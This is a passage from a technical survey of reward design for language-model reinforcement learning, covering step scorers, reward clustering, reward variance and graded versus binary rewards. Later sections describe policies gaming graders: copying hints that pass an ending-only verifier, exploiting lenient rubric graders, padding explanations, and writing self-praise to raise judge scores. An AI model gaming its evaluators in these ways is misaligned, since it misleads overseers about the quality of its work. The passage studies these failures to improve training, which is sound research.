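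The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on MATH with groups of eight answers per problem. Some runs used the scorer in every group, and others used it only in groups where every answer was wrong. The table gives the average accuracy over six maths tests.

| Reward | Where the scorer applies | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | Nowhere | 24.8 |
| Product of the step scores | Every group | 10.0 |
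| Product of the step scores | All-wrong groups | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages | Every group | 21.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages | All-wrong groups | 27.8 |

Where the trainer used the scorer mattered far more than how it combined the step scores. Simply multiplying the step scores did much worse than verdicts until the scorer was restricted to groups in which every answer was wrong, where it did slightly better. The more elaborate step advantages added only another 1.1 points.

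The gain over verdicts is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 20% across the six tests. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points, mostly from about ten more correct answers on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems. Dr. GRPO reached 26.6% with verdicts alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

To see whether policies game the scorer, Agrawal and colleagues trained on nearly 3,000 MATH prompts that the 1.5B model still always failed after one pass of GRPO. They then graded the answers with the scorer used in training, with a second scorer, Math-Shepherd, and with the correctness check:

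| Training | Training scorer | Second scorer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores alone | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The policy trained on the product received a far higher score from its own scorer and a much lower one from the other. This disagreement is good evidence of gaming. Wrong answers that scored highly were also longer, with more steps and recurring stock words. The low share of correct answers is little evidence by itself, because it is equally low for VeriGate.

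Training on the product still helped on these prompts, despite the gaming. The policy trained on it averaged 23.4% on the six tests, compared with 24.7% for VeriGate and 14.9% for the policy trained on verdicts, which gave almost no signal. The 7B model trained on the product in every group scored only about a point below the one trained on verdicts. Using a step scorer alone can therefore ruin training but doesn't always do so.

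VeriGate's defence against gaming relies partly on a proof by Agrawal and colleagues that shifting or rescaling all the summed scores for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged. Ordinary GRPO already has this property, and the proof doesn't cover a policy that raises the sums unevenly by making its solutions longer.

The gate itself offers better protection because it limits the scorer to some of the prompts, but the scorer is least reliable on those prompts. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH500 but poorly on harder problem sets, where many correct solutions scored low. Because the method divides by the standard deviation, updates from groups that use the scorer are no weaker than updates from other groups.

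### Software agents that compare their own failures

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* keeps updates small for groups in which every attempt failed. The policy, which is trained to repair software, also acts as the judge. It compares pairs of its own attempts that received the same verdict and chooses the one with the better debugging. A statistical model turns these preferences into a score q between −1 and 1. Scores near the group's average count as zero, so weak preferences don't affect the reward.

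In the main experiments, only failed attempts get a graded reward:

passed attempt: 1

failed attempt: 0.15 × q

The training uses RLOO's baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When all eight attempts in a group fail, the best one can get an advantage of at most 0.17, whereas a lone success among eight gets 1. The coefficient of 0.15 therefore limits the judge's influence, as α was meant to do in HERO.

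After 270 training steps with the graded reward, Qwen3-14B solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 31.0% after training on verdicts alone. After 400 steps, the figures were 34.7% and 32.1%. For Qwen3-32B after 270 steps, they were 35.5% and 34.4%. The graded reward also produced better results on two other benchmarks in every setting. The differences are small, but they are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

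In a control run that replaced the judge's scores with random numbers in the same range, Qwen3-14B solved 30.9%, no better than with verdicts alone. The gain therefore depended on the judge's ranking, not merely on having some signal in every group. HERO's experiments lack this control.

Grading only failed attempts (33.2%) worked as well as grading all attempts (33.1%) and better than grading only successful ones (32.0%). This agrees with HERO's result. Ranking failures can guide the model towards the goal, which successful attempts have already reached.

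The policy judged its own attempts with its current weights, as in Cohere's self-grading experiment, but it chose between two attempts instead of deciding whether each was good, so it couldn't raise the reward by approving everything. As the judge, it also saw the reference repair, which it didn't see while working. Even so, it agreed only moderately with a stronger judge, Kimi K2.5, with an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.5. Agreement fell somewhat late in training. The comparisons slowed training by about 20%.

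### When partial credit reinforces a broken output

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, warn against giving any partial credit to outputs that fail a hard check. Their policy wrote a small program and a description of how another model should call it. The reward was the sum of a checker's score, the share of test questions answered with the tool, and half of a judge's score. If the description named a function that wasn't in the program, the other model couldn't call the tool, and the checker gave it 0. But the judge only halved its score for this error, so an unusable tool could still earn some reward.

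The share of outputs that failed the check fell from 34.9% at the first training step to 2.6% at the fifth, then jumped to 23.9% and 28.6% at the next two. Tam and colleagues argue that the judge's partial credit helped cause the jump. In their example, a broken tool with a judge score of 0.4 still earns 0.2, which they call a leak that rewards structural failures.

But a broken tool with a positive reward can still have a negative advantage. According to their own analysis, GRPO reinforces a broken tool only if its total reward exceeds the group's mean. The logged mean was about 2.1 just before the jump, so a tool with a reward of 0.2 was far below it. A broken tool could earn at most 0.25, because even a perfect judge score was halved twice. In a group of eight, one working tool with a reward of 2.1 puts the mean above 0.25 even if the other seven earn nothing. Partial credit made the penalty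 for broken tools about a tenth smaller, but it could reinforce them only in groups where nearly every tool was broken, which should have been rare at a failure rate of 2.6%.

Tam and colleagues also write that a tool that failed the check never reached the judge. If so, broken tools got no partial credit, and the leak can't explain the jump. Their other explanation is more plausible. The judge and the test questions both favoured programs split into several functions, and the policy may have split its programs so much that the named function disappeared. Withholding the judge's score from broken tools wouldn't prevent this, because the policy would still learn the style from working ones. The evidence for either explanation comes from seven steps of one run.

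They advise using the judge only among outputs that pass the check. VeriGate does the reverse, and HERO and the software agents gained most from ranking failures. The right choice depends on the kind of failure. Ranking wrong solutions or unsuccessful repairs is useful because they can contain most of a correct one, but there is no use in ranking tools by elegance if nobody can call them.

A trainer can give unusable outputs a fixed low reward and rank only the other failures. Under HERO, that reward would have to be below −0.05. A reward of zero would fall in the middle of the range for wrong answers, so an unusable output would outrank some real attempts.

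## Rounding a reward model's scores into steps

HERO and VeriGate depend on a checker to limit what a learned scorer can do, but many tasks have no checker and leave only a reward model. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) round the reward model's scores so that answers of about the same quality earn exactly the same reward. In their GRPO experiments, this sometimes kept a policy from collapsing and usually did little harm. It works because much of the fine detail in a reward model's score has nothing to do with quality, but when the fine detail is itself the goal, rounding makes the trained model much worse.

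### Equally good answers, unequal scores

The prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several equally correct answers. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scores Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scores −18.8, higher than Farah.

A second reward model, ArmoRM, uses a much smaller scale but has the same problem. The table compares the advantages from ArmoRM's scores with those from exact verdicts for eight answers, taken as one GRPO group.

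| Answer | Title won | ArmoRM score | Advantage from score | Advantage from verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | 0.084 | +1.90 | +0.58 |
| Simona Halep | Women's singles | 0.074 | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | 0.048 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | 0.042 | −0.26 | +0.58 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | 0.032 | −0.78 | +0.58 |
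| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | 0.031 | −0.83 | +0.58 |
| Jack Sock | None | 0.035 | −0.63 | −1.73 |
| Martina Hingis | None | 0.031 | −0.83 | −1.73 |

The scores would teach the policy to name singles champions. They would also discourage naming either of the men's doubles champions more strongly than naming Sock.

Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity. They measure it separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad, using a tolerance ε below which a difference in scores counts as a tie:

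discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM scores the right answer clearly above the wrong one in 7 of the 12 mixed pairs, but it scores only 3 of the 16 equally good pairs as equal.

Standard tests of reward models barely measure specificity, because they mostly check whether a model gives the highest score to the one answer known to be better. The best models pass 94% of the time on RewardBench, a widely used test, and 84% on its successor. In the successor, prompts with several right answers count for only a sixteenth of the total.

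### A perfect ranking that still separates equals

A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still be oversensitive. Suppose that answers fall into whole-numbered quality levels u, and that the score is

r = s × u + d + η

Here s is the gap between neighbouring levels, d is a constant for the prompt, and η is the effect of everything else the reward model responds to, such as tone. If η always lies between −s/2 and s/2, it cannot make a worse answer score higher than a better one.

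With s = 10 and d = 0, wrong answers (level 0) score between −5 and 5 and right answers (level 1) between 5 and 15, so every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But two right answers may score 6 and 14, which is a larger gap than between a right answer at 6 and a wrong one at 4. GRPO would then favour one kind of right answer over the other, and because η depends on the answer, a policy can learn to raise η.

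Ignoring small differences only partly solves the problem. If η is spread evenly over its range and the tolerance is a fraction ε of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)². Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78% and specificity is 89%. A cut-off halfway between the two levels, at 5 in the example, gives 100% for both.

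That result assumes the trainer knows where the cut-off belongs for each prompt, and that η never moves an answer's score across it. Viswanathan and colleagues also consider normally distributed η, which makes scores from the two levels overlap. If the gap between levels is twice the standard deviation of η, the raw score ranks 92% of right–wrong pairs correctly and 8% the wrong way round. The halfway cut-off ranks 71% correctly and only 2.5% the wrong way round, and ties the rest. Rounding therefore removes most of the harmful comparisons but also loses many correct ones.

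### Clustering the scores

The trainer doesn't know the quality levels, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the scores in each group. Their method, reward clustering, has four steps:

1. The trainer scores each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the reward model's units on each pass. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation σ, a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.
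2. For each pair of answers, the trainer computes the probability that their scores are within a distance Δ of each other. It treats the difference as normally distributed, with mean μ_i − μ_j and variance σ_i² + σ_j², where μ is the answer's estimated score.
3. It merges answers into clusters, closest first, but only while every pair inside a cluster has a probability above a threshold p* of being equivalent.
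4. It orders the clusters by their mean score and gives every answer in a cluster the same whole number as its reward, with higher numbers for better clusters.

GRPO then runs as usual on the whole numbers. These numbers, like the ranks that Niu and colleagues use, don't preserve the distances between scores, but clustering also allows ties. When all the answers in a group fail with almost identical scores, they can fall into one cluster, leaving no differences for the division by the standard deviation to amplify.

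Δ has to suit each reward model's scale. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* using 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1, they set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If dropout moved each Wimbledon score by about 1 point, Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would form the upper cluster, and these three right answers would no longer be ranked against each other. Cabal and Farah, the men's doubles champions, would fall in the lower cluster with Sock and Hingis and still count as wrong, because clustering doesn't correct the reward model's ranking.

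For ArmoRM, Δ is 0.08, which is larger than the range of its Wimbledon scores. Unless dropout moved those scores by more than about 0.02, all eight answers would fall into one cluster and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested clustering on the RewardBench 2 prompts that have several right answers. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by less than a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt. All figures are percentages.

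| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

The paper calls the loss of discriminative ability modest. That description fits the two Skywork models better than GRM, which lost 14 points. All four models got worse on the benchmark's own measure, by 6 to 23 points. To succeed on that measure, a model must place every right answer above every wrong one, so it fails if even one cluster contains both.

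The dropout step may also matter less than its role in the method suggests. In an appendix, Skywork V1 did no better with 12 dropout scores per answer than with three. The same appendix gives a specificity of 43.6% for the default of four scores, well below the 52.5% in the main results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### A reward model that likes hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether rounding protects a policy from a known bias by training reward models to favour hedging. They collected answers to instructions that a program can check and arranged them in pairs. Most pairs contained a correct answer and an incorrect one in the same style. The rest contained a hedged answer, full of words such as "possibly" and "maybe", and an equally correct confident one, with the hedged answer labelled as better. They trained one reward model with 10% hedging pairs and another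 with 20%, then used each to train policies.

With 20% hedging pairs, the policy trained on raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it learned to hedge. When given a riddle whose answer was a casino, it answered correctly at step 32 but included "possibly" and "most likely". By step 112, it used "possibly" in nearly every clause. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged a little early on, but answered "I am a Casino" by step 64 and again at step 112. With 10% hedging pairs, training on raw scores still reduced accuracy, but the hedging was less obvious.

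Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores is simpler than clustering, and it worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. Clipping leaves small score differences intact, including those caused by a mild preference for hedged language. Clustering removes these differences as long as the bias is smaller than the width of a cluster. The experiment meets that condition by design, because correctness pairs outnumber hedging pairs by at least four to one. A reward model with a stronger bias would put hedged and confident answers in different clusters, and GRPO would then reinforce hedging at full strength.

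Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a 32-billion-parameter chatbot for emotional support, a task with no definable correct answer. With a conventional reward model that returns a single number, discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones and delayed reward hacking.

Their final system also uses discrete rewards, but from a judge that reasons before it decides. An answer gets the empathy reward only if the judge prefers it to a reference answer written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose middling references, rated 3 out of 5. The reference acts as a cut-off that adapts to each conversation, so there is no Δ to estimate. Once an answer beats the reference, appealing more to the judge does not increase the reward.

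A policy can still learn to exploit a grader when the rewards are coarse. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised a verifier's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Four public reward models

The second GRPO experiment in *Discretizing Reward Models* uses reward models as released. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30,000 maths and instruction-following prompts and 30,000 prompts from real chats, with no checker. They used groups of eight answers, two KL penalty strengths and three runs per setting. They tested the policies on IFEval, GSM8K and MATH, giving 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores.

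Clustering gave a significant improvement in ten of the 24 comparisons and a significant loss in none. "Significant" here means a difference of more than one standard deviation, which in practice requires that the one-standard-deviation ranges around the two averages don't overlap. With three runs each, this is slightly looser than the usual 5% standard. Even so, chance would produce only one or two such differences in 24 independent comparisons, but these aren't fully independent because each pair of policies supplies three of them.

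The untrained model scored 47.2% on MATH. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the three runs.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Raw (%) | Clustered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
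| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

On this test, clustering helped most in the three settings where training on raw scores had made the policy worse, which were ArmoRM at both penalties and GRM at the weaker one. Clustering reduced the decline in all three, but each policy was still worse than before training. In the other five settings, the differences were small or favored raw scores.

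The claim of no significant losses also depends on how the criterion treats unstable runs. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average fell by 18 points, but this doesn't count as a significant loss because the three clustered runs varied so much. The average and spread suggest that one run scored close to zero and the other two about 50%. The policy from the low-scoring run had started answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. Viswanathan and colleagues report the same failure with clustered ArmoRM scores at the weaker penalty, and note that it also affected policies trained on raw scores. Clustering made such failures less common.

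For GRM, raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the raw result by 9.0 points, more than the 6.4 points gained by clustering at the weaker penalty. For ArmoRM, clustering helped a great deal and the stronger penalty barely helped. Someone whose policy is drifting could reasonably try the penalty first, because changing it takes almost no effort. Clustering lengthened training by 15%, since the reward model has to score every answer several times.

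All the policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the experiment compares clustering only with raw scores. A simple cut-off at the group's median, or GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, might have given the same protection with less work.

### Does a good teacher need high variance?

Rounding seems to conflict with an earlier argument that a reward model should spread its scores widely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's answers to one prompt. When it is low, all the answers the policy is likely to write earn about the same reward, and the policy gradient is close to zero. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

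V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound doesn't depend on accuracy, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still be a very slow teacher.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, treating ArmoRM's score as the true reward. One of their reward models ranked all answers exactly as ArmoRM did but squeezed the scores closer together, giving a variance of 0.111. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the less accurate models even worked better than training on the true reward.

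Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division would cancel any shrinking of reward differences within a group, as long as they all shrink by the same factor. It therefore already addresses part of the problem that Razin and colleagues describe, but it also amplifies noise.

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that what matters is where the variance comes from. The variance of the scores on a prompt splits into two parts:

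Var(r) = variance between quality levels + average variance within a level

Of the variance in ArmoRM's eight Wimbledon scores, 18% lies between right and wrong answers, and this part teaches the policy to write better answers. The other 82% lies between equally good answers and rewards the policy for differences that don't matter. Razin and colleagues' measure counts both parts in ArmoRM's favour.

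The two positions partly agree. In the RLOO experiment, variance alone correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it didn't produce a matching rise in true reward because it was inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also found that training long enough on an imperfect reward model could lower the true reward.

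However, their experiments can't settle the question of equally good answers, because they use ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. A difference of taste between two correct answers therefore counts as a real difference in quality, and a policy that learned to prefer singles champions would appear to have improved.

Clustering carries the risk that Razin and colleagues warn about. If Δ is too wide, good and bad answers share a cluster, the useful variance disappears too, and learning slows or stops. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that rounding could therefore lower the best performance a policy reaches.

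### When the score is the goal

In some tasks, every difference in score is a difference in quality. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image model to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. The reward compares the predicted box with the true one:

reward = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

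A perfect box scores 1. A box of the right size scores about 0.9 if it is shifted sideways by 5% of its width, and 0.5 if it is shifted by a third. A program computes this score exactly, and the score is what the trainer wants to raise. So two boxes with different scores are never equally good, and the reward can't be oversensitive.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared this graded reward with two binary versions. One gave a reward of 1 for any overlap above 0.5, and the other for any overlap above 0.75. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which the model's most likely box exceeded each of three overlap thresholds.

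| Reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, cut-off 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Verdict, cut-off 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Graded overlap | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Training with each verdict produced a model that did well up to that verdict's cut-off and much worse beyond it. If a box a quarter of a width off gets full reward, training doesn't push the model to place it closer. Sampling more boxes per image didn't help, because the verdict doesn't record how far off each box is.

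The training objective also differed between these runs. The binary runs used MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the chance of success. The graded run used TailRL, the paper's own method, which maximises

the average over thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of log P(reward > τ)

With a binary reward, every threshold describes the same event, so TailRL and MaxRL are the same. With a graded reward, the logarithm gives extra weight to high scores that the policy rarely reaches. Each threshold has one unit of credit, which the answers above it share equally. In the earlier example of eight maths answers, this rule gives the near miss an advantage of almost exactly zero after subtracting the mean, compared with +0.28 under GRPO. Part of the lead at the strictest level may therefore come from this weighting rather than the graded reward.

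Ramasubramanian and colleagues didn't train GRPO on the binary rewards, so it is unclear how much it would gain from the graded one. They trained GRPO and RLOO on the graded reward with 1,024 boxes per image, and both did worse than TailRL with only 16, even at the loosest level. MaxRL with binary rewards matched TailRL at that level, so it probably beat GRPO with the graded reward there, suggesting that the choice of objective can matter as much as the choice of reward.

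In another of their experiments, an exact graded reward led GRPO to a low-reward strategy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow programs, and each rewrite received a reward of 0 if it was incorrect and otherwise its speedup factor. Copying the original therefore gave a reward of 1 with little risk. Under GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy, and its average reward settled just below 1. Under TailRL, it tried riskier rewrites, which were correct less often but raised its average reward to 2.92. A cut-off slightly above 1 would have given copying a reward of 0. But only 2.1% of the model's initial rewrites were both correct and faster, so if those successes were spread evenly over the programs, about 70% of groups of 16 would have contained none and produced no update.

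## How policies exploit verdicts and scores

The model that learned to copy slow programs received rewards that matched the quality of its answers. When a grader makes mistakes, a policy can also earn reward for wrong answers, even if the rewards are binary. In the experiment mentioned earlier, GRPO training on verdicts raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

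### A verifier that checks only the ending

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin had Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The correct answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a wrong answer as a hint, but its last two digits were correct, so copying it earned full reward.

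The model was first trained on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending, then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds on only 320 answers in total. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs, and a second starting mixture gave a similar result.

The set-up made the exploit easy to find because accepted wrong answers already outnumbered correct ones when GRPO began (39.1% to 30.5%). The experiment therefore shows how quickly GRPO can make an existing exploit more common, but not how often a policy develops one.

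### When accepted errors spread

The verifier gives a copied hint the same reward as a correct answer, so it is not obvious why copying should win. Moya and colleagues derive a condition. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer. Then q grows exactly when

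(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The term with q is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. The other term can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

The simplest case is a policy that chooses among three answers, one of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The condition then becomes −1 + 2q > 0, so accepted errors increase relative to correct answers exactly when they are already more common. This happens because training more often reinforces the kind that the policy samples more often. In the digit experiment, q started at 56%.

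When answers share parameters, errors can come to dominate from a smaller initial proportion. In simulations where q began at 30%, correctness rose at first, because the policy was also giving fewer rejected answers, and then fell. When q began at 10%, correctness kept rising.

The proof assumes exact gradient steps and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. GRPO's steps are noisy and normalised, but the digit experiment had the same outcome.

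### What the training log can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training log alone can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers, even if the log includes every answer, verdict, probability and gradient. Suppose that every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. The policy then receives the same updates and training leaves the same log, so any alarm computed from the log goes off equally often in both worlds.

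Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the log, because it would be the same if the labels "correct" and "accepted error" were swapped. For the same reason, no correction based only on the log can guarantee fewer errors without the risk of losing correct answers.

A person who reads the answers may see that they are wrong, but only by using knowledge of the task that the verifier didn't supply. The same argument applies to soft scores, since a fixed scorer would return the same numbers in both worlds.

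Scores can still show changes that verdicts hide, as Cole (2026) points out in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*. If a policy's failures move closer to the cut-off, no verdict changes. Cole stretched a judge's scores towards or away from the cut-off, one criterion at a time. None of the 14 stretches changed the verdicts, but all 14 became visible when the judge could also give a middle grade. Even continuous scores do not reveal a change that raises every criterion just as real improvement would. Cole constructed such a change, but four searches found no natural example. Recording the scores lets a trainer see changes that verdicts hide, even if the policy is rewarded with verdicts.

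### A weak and a strong grader

In open-ended tasks, the grader usually makes many small judgments. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the grader credited.

Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each subject. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and defined

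exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited items

| Subject | Training grader | Items wrongly credited before training (%) | Exploitation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| Science | Weak | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| Medicine | Strong | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

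By the end of training with the weak grader, the panel judged most of the newly rewarded answers to be wrong. This is a cautious estimate because all three judges had to agree. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed almost the same rise.

The rate could also rise for a less worrying reason. The policy writes a new answer at each check, so some items switch from failed to met by chance, and these switches make up more of the total once real progress stops. But on a separate test, HealthBench, the medical policy's score with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score with the strong grader kept improving.

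The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The graders credited an item when the answer met only some of its requirements, implied what it should have stated, or covered the right topic but not the precise claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

Each of these mistakes is a wrong verdict on one item, and under partial credit the policy earns reward from every one. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with an all-or-nothing reward, so they can't say how much exploitation it would prevent.

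### Better rubric scores, worse answers

The strong grader solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, judge models given the rubric preferred the policy trained with that grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

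The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being accurate or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion items met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and a test with rebalanced rubrics would provide stronger evidence.

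Graders can also reward an answer for including favourable statements about its own quality. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores increasingly wrote that its answers met the rubric, even when they left out the required derivation, and the judge could still give those answers high scores.

### Padding an explanation

A panel of language models can share blind spots with the grader it checks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task where a program can compute the true score of every answer. An access-control policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The language model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features caused each decision.

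The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with group-relative advantages, rewarding it with either this exact score or a degraded grader's score. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

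| Training grader | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
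| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the two graders that ignored irrelevant citations. It cited more and more features, and both graders gave its explanations nearly perfect scores. In one case, it cited eight features where three settled the decision. Arunkumar and colleagues call these graders optimistic because they score explanations above their true value.

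The grader with outdated rules scored answers far too low, but this did little harm because it ranked them almost correctly, and group-relative training depends mostly on the ranking. The language-model judge also ranked answers well, and training with it matched training on the exact score.

The policy could not exploit random errors, but 30% noise still left the true score as low as padding did. A grader can therefore ruin training even when the policy can't exploit it. The right-or-wrong check of the decision failed because the policy already made the right decision almost every time, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

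When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software and a second model, the grader that checked only sufficiency lowered the true score in all ten runs, by 0.02 to 0.10. The drop in the original runs was 0.22, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. In one repeat, checking only the decision lowered the true score as much as checking only sufficiency.

Turning the sufficiency score into a verdict would probably not have stopped the padding, because an explanation that cites nearly every feature is sufficient. The grader needs to penalise irrelevant citations. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly argues that graded rewards are safer the more closely they track the goal. It treats the overlap between two boxes as a safe reward and partial credit for steps of a solution as a less safe one.

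### How much each trick earns

To isolate the effect of using graded scores, suppose a judge scores a group of eight answers, two of them correct. It gives the correct answers 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.05, except where the table lists another score. A trick changes one answer's score without improving the answer. Answers scoring above 0.5 count as correct under the binary verdict, and GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation.

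| Effect of the trick | Change in score | Advantage from verdict | Advantage from soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer stays below the cut-off | 0.05 to 0.40 | −0.58, unchanged | −0.58 to +0.21 |
| Wrong answer crosses the cut-off | 0.45 to 0.55 | −0.58 to +1.29 | +0.33 to +0.55 |
| Correct answer gains polish | 0.95 to 0.99 | +1.73, unchanged | +1.73 to +1.78 |

If a trick raises an answer's score but leaves it below the cut-off, it does not change the reward under a binary verdict. Under a soft score, the same trick turns the answer's advantage from negative to positive. The verdict is much easier to exploit when the trick lifts the score past the cut-off, because an increase of only 0.10 then earns the full reward.

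Polish hardly affects the advantages in this group, but it can determine them when every answer is correct. If seven correct answers score 0.90 and an eighth, more polished one scores 0.91, the polished answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while verdicts would give no update.

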